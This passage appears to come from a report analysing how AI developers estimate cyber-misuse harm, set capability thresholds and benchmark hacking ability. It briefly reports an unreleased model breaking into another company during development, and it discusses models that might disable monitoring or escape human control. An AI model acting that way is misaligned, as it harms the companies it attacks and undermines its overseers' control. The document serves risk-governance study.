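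The previous autumn, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had similarly described attackers as adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. OpenAI also saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's description probably still fits many criminals, but not the most advanced attacks, such as GTG-1002 and the ARTEX campaigns, in which the attackers organised their work around AI agents.

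In November 2026, after Google had seen more of those attacks, its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Hindustan Times that most attackers were still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". This is close to Verizon's conclusion. Hultquist's assessment carries extra weight because Google also investigates break-ins and had just reported exploit_agent, which itself relied on known flaws.

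Verizon's figures support Hultquist's point about known flaws. About 80% of the listed flaws that attackers exploited almost every day dated from before 2024, so organisations had roughly two years or more to fix them. An attacker does not need AI to use a flaw that old, though an AI agent can try it against many more victims.

Speed matters more when a flaw has just become public. Organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw on the government's list, up from 32 days the year before. Even in good years, 60 to 70% of cases were still open after the first week. The PaperCut attacks began four days after the flaws became public, so an organisation that took the median time to install the fix would have been exposed to them for more than five weeks.

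## How developers estimate the harm from misuse

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before there are records of breaches involving it, so it must estimate what attackers would do with a new ability and how much damage would follow. The usual starting point is the formula introduced earlier: attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

### A worked example

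The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 extortion groups each make 10 attempts a year without AI, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year (200 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million). Now suppose a developer builds a model that would let each group make 30 attempts a year and succeed 8% of the time. If every group used it, expected harm would rise to $480 million a year.

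Suppose the groups can already download an open-weight model that allows 20 attempts at a 6% success rate. Expected harm is then $240 million a year before the new model appears, and the release adds another $240 million, which is its marginal risk. A developer that ignored the open-weight model might conclude that the release would add $380 million a year.

The answer depends heavily on each assumption. Every row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

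| Changed assumption | Harm with the new model | Harm with only the open-weight model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $480 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| The new model raises success to 7%, not 8% | $420 million | $240 million | $180 million |
| The open-weight model already allows 25 attempts at 7% | $480 million | $350 million | $130 million |
| The new model attracts 100 more groups | $720 million | $240 million | $480 million |
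| Safeguards keep half the groups on the open-weight model | $360 million | $240 million | $120 million |
| Defenders use the new model to fix flaws, so success stays at 5% | $300 million | $240 million | $60 million |

Changing the success rate by one percentage point changes the marginal risk by a quarter, and nobody can measure a success rate that precisely. The number of attempts is almost as hard to measure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. According to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), researchers have widely studied the costs of damaging cyber incidents, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative, even when AI isn't involved.

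### Google DeepMind's search for expensive stages

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, avoids most of these numbers by looking at the time, money and skill an attacker needs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI will make easy the stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. They compare their method to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. They wanted a basket of typical attacks so that they could track the resources these attacks required as AI improved.

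Researchers studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other break-ins. From these, they chose seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and floods of traffic that knock a website offline. They divided an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final goal.

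Rodriguez and colleagues then estimated which stages of an attack cost the most. Ten offensive security experts at Google each studied two of 13 major attacks since 2010, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the Equifax data breach. For every stage, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the time into dollars using a $500,000 salary, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

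| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malware or exploit) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Final actions, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling the infected machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

On these averages, an AI model that made weaponisation free would cut the cost of an attack by 36%, so a group with a fixed budget could mount about 1.6 times as many attacks. A model that made installation free would cut the cost by only 3%.

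Finally, the team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private library of the company Pattern Labs, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. It could issue up to 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 challenges: six of the ten easy ones, four of the 28 medium and one of the 12 hard. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

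That conclusion concerns a model from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. A second finding remains more relevant. The model succeeded on 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection or identification, compared with about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws, yet most tests of AI hacking concentrated on exploiting flaws. Later evidence showed that the users of 84% of the banned accounts in Anthropic's sample wanted help avoiding detection.

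The framework helps a developer decide which stages of an attack to examine, but it does not estimate harm. Its published results are success rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall. Cheaper attacks cause more harm only if cost was limiting the attackers, and a spy service may worry more about getting caught. The costs are also based on 13 exceptionally damaging attacks, which may not represent smaller ones. For example, a small gang that logs in with a stolen password may not need to build an exploit, so cheaper exploits would not reduce its costs.

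### SaferAI's nine risk models

Murray and colleagues, the SaferAI team, try to estimate the harm in dollars. For each of their nine scenarios, they first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. They used crime statistics, past cases and security companies' data, and had a specialist review each result.

Murray and colleagues then had to connect these factors to something measurable about an AI model, but no hacking benchmark did this directly. An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), pointed out that a benchmark score could not show whether a model could, for instance, carry out a ransomware attack by itself. They therefore asked 43 cybersecurity experts to make the connection, and nine took part.

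In a typical question, experts estimated how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete one step of an attack on a certain target, with help from an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay researchers to find them. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

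One scenario, ransomware against a small company, had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates. The human experts made estimates only for that scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

A computer combined the experts' answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. This produced a spread of possible yearly losses for each scenario. The team ran the calculation for the best AI available in October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

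The AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Neither beginners nor experts consistently benefited more from AI. None of the four factors in the formula explained most of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor.

Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. Claude attributed this to AI tools that would hinder skilled hackers and sometimes mislead them. But Claude also tended to give narrower ranges than those it was given for the world without AI. This removed some extreme losses and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall comes from the method. The GTG-1002 campaign is another reason to doubt that AI hinders state spies.

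The estimates for the ransomware scenario, which both human experts and Claude assessed, were uncertain. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the experts' results, a few enormous losses pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Some individual answers were also odd, such as one expert's value for a factor that was only a third of its level without AI.

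Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The figures are also based on AI models that newer ones have surpassed. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Two models then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. SaferAI's method can account for better models only until they solve every task in the two benchmarks, because further gains in ability can't raise their scores after that.

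A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary for a wider audience, raised a more basic objection. He thought it would be more accurate to describe a new AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do. He argued that SaferAI's formula treats its factors as independent, even though a profitable attack attracts more attackers and heavy losses make companies spend more on defence. Experts who agree on every narrow question may still disagree about how to combine the answers, and the formula doesn't show that disagreement.

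SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question may lead each of them to imagine a different scenario. A single total also wouldn't show which stage of the attack contributes most. SaferAI accepted that leaving out people's reactions was probably its biggest weakness, and it hopes to use both methods and compare them. Using both seems right. A developer needs the breakdown to choose where to put its safeguards, but the total matters more for deciding whether to release a model, and on that question the commenter has the better argument.

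### From nine scenarios to the whole world

SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so they cannot give the total effect of a model's release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds on SaferAI's method but starts from the global cost of cybercrime without AI, which it puts at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure includes spending on defence but excludes the theft of intellectual property. The paper treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

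Because that interval is wide, the range for any added harm calculated from it is also wide. If a new AI model raised the total by 10%, the added harm would be $50 billion using the central estimate, but could be anywhere from $10 billion to $100 billion.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. Ordinary paid access counts as 1. Access for vetted users only is below 1, and publishing the weights, which ends the developer's control, can be above 1. With an invented multiplier of 0.2 for vetted users, the $50 billion would fall to $10 billion. The team says that its multipliers, success rates and attack numbers are illustrative assumptions, and that the evidence is weakest for the multipliers. This gap is serious because the form of release is the factor that the developer chooses.

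Developers' own published assessments use fewer numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses ratings such as "very low but not negligible", and its four categories of catastrophic risk do not include hacking by malicious users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on test results and the judgement of an internal advisory group. Ratings in words avoid false precision, but outsiders cannot tell which assumption would have to change for the rating to change.

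### Rare and very large attacks

The formula works best for crimes that happen often enough to count. It works badly for worms, malware that spreads between computers by itself. A single launch might reach millions of machines, so the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success are no longer separate quantities. A regional power failure poses a different problem because much of the harm falls on people who weren't the target.

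An attack that has never happened also has no baseline. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no such hackers attempt this today, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and applying any multiplier to them still gives zero, which is not a useful estimate.

Even when someone can describe the disaster, its probability is largely a guess. Suppose a worm would cause $500 billion of damage. At a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, it adds $500 million to expected yearly harm, slightly more than all the extortion in the earlier example. At 1 in 10,000 it adds $50 million, and at 1 in 100, $5 billion. There are too few past cases to show which probability is right, so the largest part of a harm estimate may depend on its least reliable number.

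An average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. Losing $500 million every year and losing $500 billion once in a thousand years have the same average, but businesses and insurers can plan for the first much more easily. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* (2026) explains that insurers therefore ask how far a year's results could differ from what they expected. CyberCube has an interest in this question because it analyses hacking risks for insurers, but AI developers face it too.

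*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to measures that use the whole range of outcomes, such as value at risk, the loss that has only a small, stated chance of being exceeded. Murray and colleagues think decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount. They recommend estimating extreme losses separately, since their experts gave ranges around an average and people find extremes hard to judge by intuition. These methods don't supply the missing data, but they would stop a developer from treating a small average as proof that a catastrophe is unlikely.

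OpenAI's framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Extortion costing $480 million a year would fall far below that line. OpenAI says its wider safety measures also cover lesser harms, but the framework's strictest requirements are not designed around them.

### The argument over marginal risk

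The case for judging a release by its marginal risk is that a developer can prevent only the harm its own decision would cause. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Without comparing a model to existing tools, a developer would also have to count harm that attackers could already do with a search engine.

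OpenAI gives its closest attention only to risks that are "net new", meaning that attackers could not cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021. It also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first announce the change publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other company's.

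The main objection to measuring marginal risk is that every developer can use the last release as its baseline. Suppose expected harm starts at $100 million a year and five companies release models one after another, each raising it by 20%. No single increase looks dramatic, but after the fifth release, expected harm is about $249 million a year. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have changed nothing. The marginal risk of each is therefore zero, although together they may have caused a great deal of harm.

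OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A company that must stay safer than its least careful rival can still lower its standards each time the rival does. A fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 is harder to weaken, but OpenAI uses that comparison to decide which risks to track. When deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers what other companies have already released.

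Companies may also disagree about whether a rival's model is equivalent, and a developer that wants to release its own model has a reason to overrate the rival's. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), claims that freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If so, releasing Mythos 5 to everyone would add little risk. But the UK institute's tests in July put two leading Chinese models several months behind on hacking, and attackers could gain a lot from several months of exclusive access to a better model.

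Reporting only marginal risk, the risk a company's models add to the risk from other companies' models, hides a gradual increase in overall risk. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by also reporting the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Anterola and colleagues prefer a common minimum standard that outsiders can check, because a company with strict limits otherwise comes under pressure to loosen them to match its competitors.

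Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one release changes, and a developer that ignored it would sometimes withhold useful models for no benefit. But it is a poor measure of whether total harm has become unacceptable. A developer could report harm relative to both the best model already available and a fixed date in the past. In the example of the five companies, the last one would then report about $41 million more harm than after the fourth release and $149 million more than before the first.

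## The capability thresholds developers set

Estimates of harm are too uncertain for a developer to know exactly when a model has become too dangerous to release. Some developers therefore set capability thresholds, which means they describe in advance an ability that would worry them and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic's main safety policy, as rewritten in February 2026, has none.

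### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High if it greatly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a kind of danger with no real precedent.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from doing more. OpenAI says a model could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (those whose owners have taken extra steps to secure them). It could also do this by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which presumably means flaws that would be useful in a real attack.

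There are also two ways to reach Critical. The first is for a model with the right tools to find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is for a model to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it from theft during development and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. It must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security the model needs. It must then have them in place while development continues.

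### Google DeepMind's level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, calls its threshold "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if, compared with a world without generative AI, it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind therefore has to estimate both what the model can do and how much damage attackers would do with it. The damage estimate depends on the uncertain numbers discussed in the previous section.

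The company also sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. If a model does reach the level, staff must write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the model is released to the public.

Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for these models, which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against dishonest employees and well-funded attackers other than states. The company accepts that state hackers might want to steal such a model, but argues that automated defences and changes in people's behaviour would limit the damage, so stricter security probably doesn't justify slowing innovation. That argument depends on defenders acting quickly, but the organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already using.

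In its April revision, Google DeepMind also introduced lower "tracked capability levels", which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. These levels cover biological and other weapons and models that might escape human control, but not hacking. A model that made moderately damaging attacks much easier would therefore not reach any formal threshold.

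### Anthropic's policy

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers four kinds of catastrophe: production of known chemical or biological weapons, production of new ones, sabotage by AI models, and research so automated that it dangerously speeds up technology. The policy addresses hacking under sabotage, as a risk that a model might plant or exploit weaknesses in the organisation using it. It has no category, and so no formal threshold, for customers who use Claude to hack someone else.

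Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It handles other dangers through its usage rules and safeguards teams, and it tests each new model for potentially dangerous abilities. In practice it has taken hacking seriously, keeping its Mythos models from the public and giving Fable strong protections against hacking requests. These measures may be as strict as any that a threshold would have triggered. But without a threshold, outsiders cannot know in advance which ability would lead Anthropic to restrict a model, or show afterwards that it ignored its own limit.

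### The thresholds side by side

A threshold is easier to apply if it specifies an attacker and a target. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't specify the attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how the company meets its legal duties, sorts hacking ability into three tiers. The second tier repeats much of the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High threshold but adds that the help goes to "small organizations". The third repeats the definition of Critical.

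| Question | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attacker? | Small organisations, according to the legal document | Not specified, though OpenAI worries about people acting alone | Not specified |
| Which targets? | "Reasonably hardened" ones, or any software with flaws useful to attackers | Hardened targets, including many critical systems | Not specified, but the attacks must be "high impact" |
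| How much autonomy? | The model automates whole attacks, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | The model needs no human help beyond a general goal | None required |
| Ability or harm? | Ability | Ability | Likely harm |

For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind specifies attackers with low to medium resources, but it doesn't specify an attacker for hacking. Help to a spy service can therefore count as much as help to a beginner. The company's staff also have more room to choose which attackers to consider when they estimate harm.

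Suppose a new model can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary software, including the appointment portal of the hospital described earlier, but not in hardened browsers or operating systems.

OpenAI would probably rate this model High, because the second way of reaching High doesn't require a hardened target. It would not rate the model Critical, because both ways of reaching Critical require one. OpenAI could keep developing the model and could release it once its safeguards were good enough.

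The same test results would not settle the matter for Google DeepMind. Its staff would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how quickly software makers would fix the flaws. If they expected 1,000 extra attacks on small clinics at $100,000 each, the total would be $100 million, and it is unclear from the level's wording whether that is severe. If they thought someone might use one flaw to shut hospitals across a country, they would have a much stronger case that the model had reached the level. Two careful teams could therefore agree about what the model could do but disagree about whether it had reached the level.

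At Anthropic, the result would not trigger anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company might restrict the model heavily or hardly at all, depending on how it judged the case.

The hospital is in danger under all three policies unless the safeguards work. The difference between High and Critical matters a great deal to a power company or browser maker with strong defences, but little to an organisation that a High model can already break into.

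### Why Critical applies before release

Before a model is released, a thief might copy it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might break into a computer system during a test. Limits on customers cannot prevent these harms. OpenAI also worries that a very capable model could attack the company's own infrastructure. If the model disabled the monitoring there, OpenAI could miss other dangers too.

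The last of these worries came true in the Hugging Face break-in, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes to an unreleased OpenAI model. That model was not Astra, the first model OpenAI designated Critical. A model that OpenAI had not designated Critical had therefore already compromised another company during development, which suggests that the framework's strictest development rules begin too late.

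OpenAI has partly corrected this. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and all testing that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates Sol as High, so some protections during development now apply to models below Critical, regardless of what the older text requires.

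Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for models it releases outside the company. Before release, it relies on protecting the model's weights, checking employees' backgrounds and limiting access. It has a separate tracked level for models that might undermine human control, which does cover risky internal use. If a Google model broke out of a hacking test, the company would probably handle it under that level rather than its cyber threshold.

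### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's designations in 2026 are the best public example of a threshold in use. By December 2025, the company was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

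In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its Astra model, and paused any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical after the model broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in tests. The company also said Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

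OpenAI acted 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. This is a sensible way to use a threshold, because a developer that waited for proof would keep training and testing a dangerous model while it gathered evidence. OpenAI says in its legal document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work but continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. That is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified the safeguards by then. Its announcements in August and September list particular measures, such as isolated test environments and closer monitoring, but do not set out a general Critical standard that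 outsiders could check them against.

OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model of its own reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the 2025 conditions.

Most of what OpenAI has announced since the Hugging Face incident concerns how it handles capable models rather than its capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before release. The company now writes safety cases, as Google DeepMind does, and believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also says it has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet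 its safety standards.

### Vague words

Critics object that nobody can say exactly when a model has crossed these thresholds. Suppose a model builds working exploits for four of the 20 hardened systems a developer tests it on. One assessor might call four "many", while another might point out that the model failed 80% of the time. "Hardened" is also vague, and its meaning changes as security improves. Protections that are unusual today may be standard in two years, so a model could then need more skill to reach the same written threshold.

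The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague" soon after OpenAI published it in 2025. It also objected to the emphasis on automation, because a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. OpenAI's wording could cover such a model, since it describes removing bottlenecks "including by" automation. But both examples that follow involve automation, so an assessor who wanted to avoid a High rating could easily read the definition narrowly.

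The same commentary said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high", but less than a year and a half later OpenAI judged that Astra had met it. The commentary expressed less concern about misuse of models that stay on the developer's computers, because people would probably notice small attacks before large ones and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is reasonable for extortion, which victims notice quickly, but less reassuring when spies use a model to find zero-days, because the exploits still work after the developer has closed the account.

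Developers reply that they cannot avoid using judgement. OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests in advance but bases its final decision on all the evidence, including the work of human experts. Google DeepMind says the science of assessing these risks is still developing and that its conclusions will often be partly subjective. A fixed score would be clearer but would quickly go out of date, as the rise from 27% to 76% in three months shows. A developer could also train a model to stay just below the limit.

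OpenAI does not seem to have used the vague wording as an excuse for delay in Astra's case. The main expert tests it described involved one browser and one operating system, and it could have argued that two systems were not "many". This is some evidence of good faith, but other companies still can't tell from it how many systems would be enough. Developers could make their thresholds clearer, without relying on a single score, by publishing examples of models that would fall just above and just below them.

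### Companies that judge themselves

The developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own product has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its commercial success, make the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

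Outsiders can find it hard to check even who does the work. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this, saying the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the April revision of that framework an improvement, but found its new governance section thin and criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

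Both companies point to outside testing in response. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra's abilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent testing of that model's hacking ability. Outside testers can catch mistakes and make it harder to hide a bad result, but they do not decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework promises outside evaluation only when the company thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

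Publishing more information doesn't always help outsiders. Google's safety report on Argon is 217 pages long, yet the blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* of often having no way to tell what the scores meant.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only under the conditions described in the previous section, which include announcing the change and staying safer than the rival.

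Google DeepMind gives itself more freedom. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider whether equally capable public models have weaker safeguards. It can also accept lower security for a model's weights if rivals protect similar models less well, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's does not require the company to publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The public might therefore not learn that a rival's weaker safeguards were part of the reason Google released a model.

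Google DeepMind argues in its defence that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. This repeats the marginal risk argument and has the same weakness, because the company itself decides whether a rival's model is equivalent. A public announcement would at least let others challenge that decision.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI proposes shared thresholds for all developers, who would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI complains that it currently has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

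Shared thresholds would reduce the pressure to copy the least careful company. But perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, seems a poor basis for a hacking threshold because it reflects general ability. Two models could score equally well even if one had much more training in finding software flaws. Other tests would have to detect that difference, and companies do not yet agree on the definitions of dangerous hacking ability those tests would need.

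### What the law requires

Developers also have legal duties that their own policies cannot remove. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both deal with severe risks from advanced models. The code sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI wrote its legal document to satisfy both California's and the EU's requirements. It is the framework California requires for how the company assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risks. For the EU, it is a public summary of how OpenAI assesses and reduces "systemic" risks and protects its models from theft. The document treats large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks as a systemic risk, including attacks that a model enables less skilled people to carry out. OpenAI must also investigate serious safety incidents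 and report them to the authorities within set deadlines when the law requires it.

The document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that cost a hospital chain $2 billion would meet the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one. Separate frauds of $100,000 each would also cost $2 billion if there were 20,000 of them, but none would come close to either threshold if each counted as its own incident.

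These duties also apply to Anthropic, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents because they define catastrophic risk differently than its policy does.

The law leaves much of the judgement to the companies. OpenAI defined its own three tiers of hacking ability and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its legal document applies mainly to models it has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The duty to protect a Critical model throughout development comes from OpenAI's own framework, which the company can rewrite.

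## How developers test a model's hacking ability

Developers judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold largely by how it performs in tests. These range from small puzzles to attacks on software that people use every day. More realistic tests usually take longer, cost more and are harder to score.

### Puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a short piece of text, called the flag, behind it. The model passes if it retrieves the flag, so a program can mark the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

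No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison, Digital Watch reports 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models' scores differ by less than Mythos Preview's own two scores do, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better at hacking.

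These challenges leave out most of an intrusion. Each tests a few skills in isolation and is known to have a solution. An attacker studying the hospital's appointment portal has no such assurance and may spend days on software with no usable flaw. The challenges also become too easy. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview solves nearly all of Cybench, the set of 40 challenges that SaferAI used in its risk models.

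AISI also uses its narrow tasks to track progress. It timed human experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, then calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, explains that the doubling times given earlier, of eight and then 4.7 months, come from this measure. Over a year, the length of task a model can complete multiplies by about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

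Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the tasks were too short to measure by how much. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit on how much text it could process. The 4.7-month estimate for the earlier trend is more certain, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

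Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, reached a similar result with ten security professionals. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Neither trend measures harm, because the tasks may not include the step where attackers get stuck.

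### Known flaws in real software

Other benchmarks use flaws that people have already found in real programs. The tester usually gives the model a description of the flaw and has it write an exploit. This is close to what an attacker does with an N-day. The table is based on Epoch AI's descriptions of four such benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model works on | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
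| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws | Crashing the flawed program but not the repaired version |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | Any of eight results, such as gaining access to files |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with standard protections on | Points for up to 16 kinds of control, with full marks for running any code the attacker likes |
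| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the core of the Linux operating system and other programs, with standard protections off | Running any code by using the flaw described |
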